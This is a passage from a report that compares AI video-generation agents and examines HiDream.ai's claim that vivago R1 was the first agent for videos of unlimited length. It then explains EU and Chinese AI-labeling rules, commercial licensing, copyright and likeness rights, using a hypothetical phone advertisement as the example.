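**invideo Agent Two** is the successor to Agent One, which won the second Physion-Arc round. invideo advertises it as four times faster at half the price, presumably compared with Agent One, with access to more than 200 image, video, audio and music models. invideo's *Introducing Playbooks* (2026), published on August 1, describes standing rules that the agent follows in every project, such as which model to use for faces. HiDream.ai was testing a similar file of brand rules in May. Agent Two comes in three levels, Lite, Pro and Ultra, and the cheapest plan includes only Lite.

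**Dreamina Octo** comes from the makers of the video editor CapCut. In June, Dreamina's *Free AI Video Agent Workflow* described a large canvas where users place pictures of characters, objects and settings. They can star the ones that later scenes must match, generate the video scene by scene, then arrange the clips on a timeline. This takes more effort than R1's chat, but it would suit an editor who needs exact timing, such as having the phone fold on the last drumbeat. Agent Two's subscribers also get a timeline editor.

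**Hailuo Video Agent** is a beta product from the Chinese company MiniMax. In an undated launch post, MiniMax said users would start with ready-made templates, then be able to edit the script, pictures and voice-over, and finally get an agent that could handle any idea from start to finish. Only the first stage was open then. R1 already offers most of what MiniMax planned for the later two stages, though MiniMax may have caught up since.

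**InkoAI Agent** is the newest of the four. DomoAI (2026), a video company in Singapore, launched it on November 13. It can take a short drama from an idea to a finished episode, with the user approving the script, characters and shots. It also shows what it will generate and waits for permission each time, which should prevent most unwanted spending but could become tiresome in a video of 60 clips.

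| Agent and date of information (2026) | Longest video | User control | Models | CLI or API | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vivago R1, October | 5 minutes per run, extendable | review and changes by chat | not named | CLI | not given |
| invideo Agent Two, August to November | not given | standing rules, timeline | more than 200 | not given | about $10 to $59 a month in a sale |
| Dreamina Octo, June | not given | canvas, starred references, timeline | Seedance 2.0, Seedream 5.0 Lite, GPT Image 2 | CLI for Dreamina, possibly not for Octo | free daily credits, paid rates not given |
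| Hailuo Video Agent, undated | not given | templates, with editing planned | not named | not given | not given |
| InkoAI Agent, November | not given | approval before each generation | 15, including Seedance 2.5 and MiniMax H3 | not given | not given |

HiDream.ai deserves some credit for being the only one of the five companies to state a maximum video length, which buyers can check. Dreamina says Octo handles "long-form" work, which could mean two minutes or twenty.

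invideo's three plans had implied rates of about $10, $24 and $59 a month during the November sale, close to vivago's $7.90, $19.90 and $59.90 in April. Credit allowances are harder to compare because a credit buys different things on each platform. For the cheapest clips in the cost table, vivago's rate was about half of invideo's, but those clips come from different models and may not look equally good. The list prices are not a strong reason to choose one company over the other.

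Rhea cites a June column by Akash Rathi, a Google product manager writing in a personal capacity, who considers software that coordinates AI models one of the weakest defenses against competitors. Critics of such products say a rival could copy one within weeks. InkoAI Agent, which also offers a single conversation, packaged skills and script approval, arrived five weeks after R1's English-language announcement. DomoAI had probably been working on it for longer than that, so the timing doesn't prove copying, but it suggests that R1's features won't set it apart for long. How consistently the agent maintains a story and its characters may be harder to copy.

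### Was R1 the first agent for videos of unlimited length?

According to 钛媒体, HiDream.ai presented R1 in July as the world's first multimodal creation agent able to generate and edit videos of unlimited length. There is only weak evidence that R1 was the first or that its videos can be any length.

Other agents could plan and assemble a whole video before R1. Six had already made minute-long videos for the first round of Physion-Arc, and HiDream.ai's own Video Agent came out in May. The claim that R1 was first therefore depends on "unlimited length".

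Each R1 run stops at five minutes, so "unlimited" can only describe projects that a user keeps extending. R1 was probably not the first agent to allow that. By June, Octo users could keep generating scenes and adding them to a timeline, and Dreamina had no stated maximum. R1 is more convenient because it plans the additions itself, while Octo leaves more of the assembly to the user, but this has little to do with length.

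Other companies make promises similar to HiDream.ai's unproven promise of coherence at any length. According to invideo, Agent Two can retrieve a costume detail or a line of dialogue from the first episode of a project "five seasons deep". Finding an old costume in a project's files is much easier than generating five seasons in which the costume never changes, and invideo, like HiDream.ai, has not shown that it can do the latter.

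APPSO made a narrower, more plausible claim in September, calling R1 the first conversational agent that could reliably generate videos of three to five minutes. In August, Rhea put the limit at about one minute for Sora 2, one to two minutes for joined Veo 3.1 shots and two minutes for Kling 3.0, all well below R1's five minutes.

In May, HiDream.ai staff told Product Hunt users that the output of the company's Video Agent was already stable at three minutes, though that mode was still in testing. R1 may have been the first conversational agent to offer five minutes in a single run, but this is hard to confirm because the other companies haven't stated their limits.

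## What must people disclose when they publish an R1 video, and what rights do they have?

In both the EU and China, a firm that publishes a realistic R1 advertisement should label it as AI-generated. HiDream.ai has a separate duty to put hidden marks in the file, but these don't replace the firm's label. A vivago subscription can include permission to use the video commercially, but it can't grant rights to anyone else's characters, face or voice.

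Suppose a small phone brand in Portugal makes the phone ad with R1. Its marketing manager writes the brief, approves the storyboard and posts the ad on the company's website and on a Chinese video app. The designer in the ad is invented. The phone is real, but R1 generated every picture of it.

| | In the EU | In China |
|---|---|---|
| HiDream.ai | hidden marks, and a way for people to check for them | hidden label in the file, usually with a visible one |
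| Phone brand | visible or audible notice if the ad counts as a deepfake | declaration when posting, using the app's labeling tool |
| Video app | no duty under Article 50 if it only hosts the ad | check for labels and inform viewers |

### When the EU rules took effect

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets transparency duties that have applied since August 2, 2026, with one exception. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave companies whose generators were on the market before August 2 until December 2 to add hidden marks. The duty to label deepfakes began in August as planned. Publishers don't have to label content generated before then, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

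HiDream.ai unveiled R1 in July but didn't open it to users worldwide until September 8, so the company probably had to mark R1's videos from that day. It could argue that R1 is a new part of vivago, which dates from 2024, and claim the extra four months. The distinction no longer matters for new videos, because the December deadline has also passed.

### Hidden marks

HiDream.ai is a "provider" under the Act, meaning a company that offers an AI system under its own name. Although it is based in Beijing, the Act applies to it if it offers R1 in the EU. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that a provider must put marks that software can read in both the pictures and the sound of a video. The provider must also give people a way to check for the marks and get an answer they can understand.

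The duty covers AI agents too, but it exempts messages between R1's agents and working materials that stay inside the production of a film or an ad. R1's keyframes may therefore be exempt until someone publishes one as a poster. If another company's agent orders the phone ad through the CLI, the finished video still needs marks because people will watch it.

R1 may use other companies' video models. The European Commission allows a provider to rely on marks that a model's developer has already added, but the provider remains responsible if those marks don't work. In R1, they could easily be lost. Each of the eight clips in the phone ad might come with a signed record of its origin, but joining them creates a new file, which may not keep any of those records. HiDream.ai would be safer adding its own mark to the finished video.

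In June, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that gives companies a recognized way to comply. For video, the code generally requires both a digitally signed, time-stamped note in the file's metadata (the descriptive data stored alongside the pictures) and a watermark that viewers can't see, according to the law firm page WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026). The two methods complement each other because metadata is easy to read but also easy to lose when someone re-exports a video, while a good watermark can survive that.

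HiDream.ai does not appear to have said which hidden marks R1's videos carry, how people can check for them or whether it has signed the code. Companies that don't sign can comply in other ways, but the European Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information.

### Does the phone ad count as a deepfake?

The phone brand is a "deployer", someone who uses an AI system professionally and decides how to use it. If the brand had hired an advertising agency and left every decision about AI to it, the agency would be the deployer. The marketing manager is not a separate deployer, because employees act for the company. Someone making an R1 video purely for fun has no duties under Article 50, but a freelancer who regularly earns money from such videos does.

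Deployers have to label deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission reads "existing" much more broadly than its ordinary meaning, to include people and things that could plausibly exist. Its guidelines specifically mention realistic AI-generated personas, so the rule could cover an invented designer.

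That reading stretches the word "existing", and the phone brand could challenge it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But putting a few words on the screen would cost the brand less than a court case.

The phone could also make the ad a deepfake. One of the Commission's examples is a generated picture of a product that could mislead people about its appearance or use, including by making it look better than it is. If R1 makes the hinge thinner than the real one, the ad fits that example closely, and it may also break the rules on misleading advertising, even with a label.

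A real product in front of an AI-generated background is generally not a deepfake, as long as the ad doesn't mislead people about the product. The brand could therefore film the real phone with a real actor and use AI only for the tram and the market, but it would lose much of the convenience of R1.

The guidelines' definition excludes unrealistic creatures that can't mislead anyone, such as mice arguing about cheese in a cheese advertisement. The Monkey King in the *Journey to the West* story is probably excluded for the same reason, but a lifelike monk walking beside him may fall within the definition.

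Creators must still disclose deepfakes in evidently artistic or fictional works, but they can do so less obtrusively to avoid spoiling the work. Claiming this lighter treatment for the phone ad would be risky for the brand, even though the ad tells a small story, because the Commission's examples of content that doesn't qualify include a synthetic influencer trying out a sponsored product. A clear, ordinary label is safer for an ad.

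### What an EU label has to do

The label must be noticeable and easy to understand, and viewers must get it by the time they first see the deepfake. A sentence in the website's terms of use would not be enough. The brand could put "This video was made with AI" in the opening shot and keep it on screen long enough to read. It could also use a platform's labeling tool if the result is equally clear.

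The European Commission expects deployers, including the brand, to take proportionate steps to keep the label visible when others distribute the ad, such as requiring it in contracts with distributors. A company outside the EU has the same labeling duty if it directs a deepfake ad at people in the EU. Under the guidelines, posting the ad on the open internet counts as directing it at them.

National authorities will do most of the enforcement. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For small firms, the limit is the lower amount, so a brand with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000.

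### China's visible and hidden labels

China's rules are in the *人工智能生成合成内容标识办法* (Measures for labeling AI-generated content), which the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other government bodies issued in March 2025. The measures took effect that September and cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes.

The Measures distinguish explicit labels, which people can clearly see or hear, from implicit labels, which providers add to the file's data. An implicit label must be in the metadata, state that the content is AI-generated, identify the provider and include a reference number. The Measures encourage invisible watermarks but don't require them.

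Services that could confuse the public, including those that generate realistic faces, must also add an explicit label. For video, this means a prominent notice on the opening picture and around the player. The Standardization Administration of China's national standard, *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), sets the format. The text's height must be at least 5% of the picture's shorter side, or 54 pixels on a 1080p video, and the text must stay on screen for at least two seconds.

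HiDream.ai's domestic service, Gouda, clearly has to follow these rules. The international site's obligation is less certain, because China's rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China. That distinction doesn't exempt the phone brand, because anyone who posts AI-generated content on a Chinese platform has to declare it and use the platform's labeling function, wherever they made it.

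The Chinese app has a larger role than a hosting site does under Article 50. It must check for an implicit label and tell viewers what it finds. If the label is missing but the user declares that the video is AI-generated, the app marks it as possibly AI-generated. If both are missing but the app detects traces of AI, it marks the video as suspected AI content.

The Measures also forbid people from maliciously deleting, altering or hiding labels. Ordinary editing software may remove metadata by accident, so the brand should keep R1's original file and check the final export before posting it.

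### vivago's downloads without a watermark

In April, vivago put a watermark on free videos and offered downloads without one on every paid plan. This doesn't necessarily break EU or Chinese rules. The EU requires the provider to add hidden marks, but a visible watermark is optional. In China, a provider can supply a file without the visible label if the user asks, but it must explain the user's labeling duties in its user agreement and keep records for at least six months.

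A video downloaded without a visible watermark may still contain hidden marks. The April page, *What is vivago.ai?*, doesn't mention them. A metadata reader would show whether an R1 file has a record of its origin. A file without that record could still have an invisible watermark, which often only the developer's own detector can read.

The watermark on free videos may not be an adequate label. If it shows only vivago's logo, viewers who don't recognize it won't know that AI made the video. Subscribers who remove the watermark should add a notice that the video is AI-generated, and free users may need one too.

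### Permission to use the ad

In April, the cheapest paid plan had no commercial license. The two more expensive plans included "full commercial usage rights", which were necessary for client work and product ads, according to the page. The phone brand would have needed one of those two plans even if the cheapest paid plan had enough credits for the video.

The page, which predates R1, also included a promise of "full commercial content ownership" with the AI Chat Agent. A license lets the brand use the ad, but ownership would normally also let it stop others from using the ad. It is unclear from the page whether the different wording was deliberate.

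Before uploading pictures of an unreleased phone, the brand should check the current terms of service to see whether HiDream.ai may train models on uploaded files, how long it keeps those files, and what happens to the license when a subscription ends. The plan page covers none of this. The terms of any outside models that R1 used may also apply.

### Can the brand stop others copying it?

A company can't give a customer copyright in a video if none exists. EU law protects a work only if it is its author's own intellectual creation, which requires free and creative choices by a person. A one-line request to R1 probably wouldn't meet that standard. The brand has a better case if the manager wrote the script, rejected several storyboards and chose how the shots fit together. Even then, copyright might cover the script and the arrangement but not each generated picture.

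In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognized copyright in a picture made with Stable Diffusion because the user had selected and adjusted the prompts and settings. A court in Zhangjiagang, China, later refused protection for AI-generated pictures of a butterfly-shaped chair because it found too little creative input from the user. R1's record of the conversation and drafts could be useful evidence of that input, so the brand should save it.

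The European Commission says the AI label doesn't weaken a copyright claim. The brand's name and logo can have trademark protection even if the video has no copyright.

### Characters and faces

The vivago skill on ClawHub lists effects named after the four Harry Potter houses, Iron Man, Snow White and Barbie, and another in the style of Studio Ghibli. HiDream.ai may have licenses for some of them, but none appear in the listing. The phone brand should not assume that a commercial plan lets it use the Iron Man effect on its designer. Passing Vivago's content review would not guarantee that the result is legal.

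The copyright risk varies between effects. Copyright generally protects a particular character but not a general style, so a soft, hand-painted look is safer than a recognizable Ghibli character. Anyone can adapt the old tale of Snow White, but not Disney's version of her. The novel *Journey to the West* is centuries old and also free to adapt, but a Monkey King who closely copies the costume and makeup of a modern television series could still infringe copyright.

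Copyright owners can also pursue the companies that make video tools. In February 2026, Disney sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter accusing it of using Disney's characters without permission to develop its video model Seedance 2.0 and of making them available to users. ByteDance replied that it respected intellectual property and would strengthen its safeguards. Better filters could stop users from generating the characters, but they wouldn't resolve the complaint about training. The dispute matters to vivago's customers because HiDream.ai's May agent reportedly could use Seedance.

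If the brand bases the designer on an employee's photograph, it needs a legal basis for using her personal data in the EU and has to follow national laws on images and voices. China's Civil Code also prohibits using technology to fake a person's likeness in a way that violates their rights. The employee's written consent should cover the ad, the countries where it will run and any reuse of her face or voice from R1's asset library, including in later ads.

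Since December 2, the European Union has banned AI systems intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers general tools if such images are a foreseeable, repeatable result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Vivago can animate photographs of people, so HiDream.ai needs safeguards that work even when users try to get around them.
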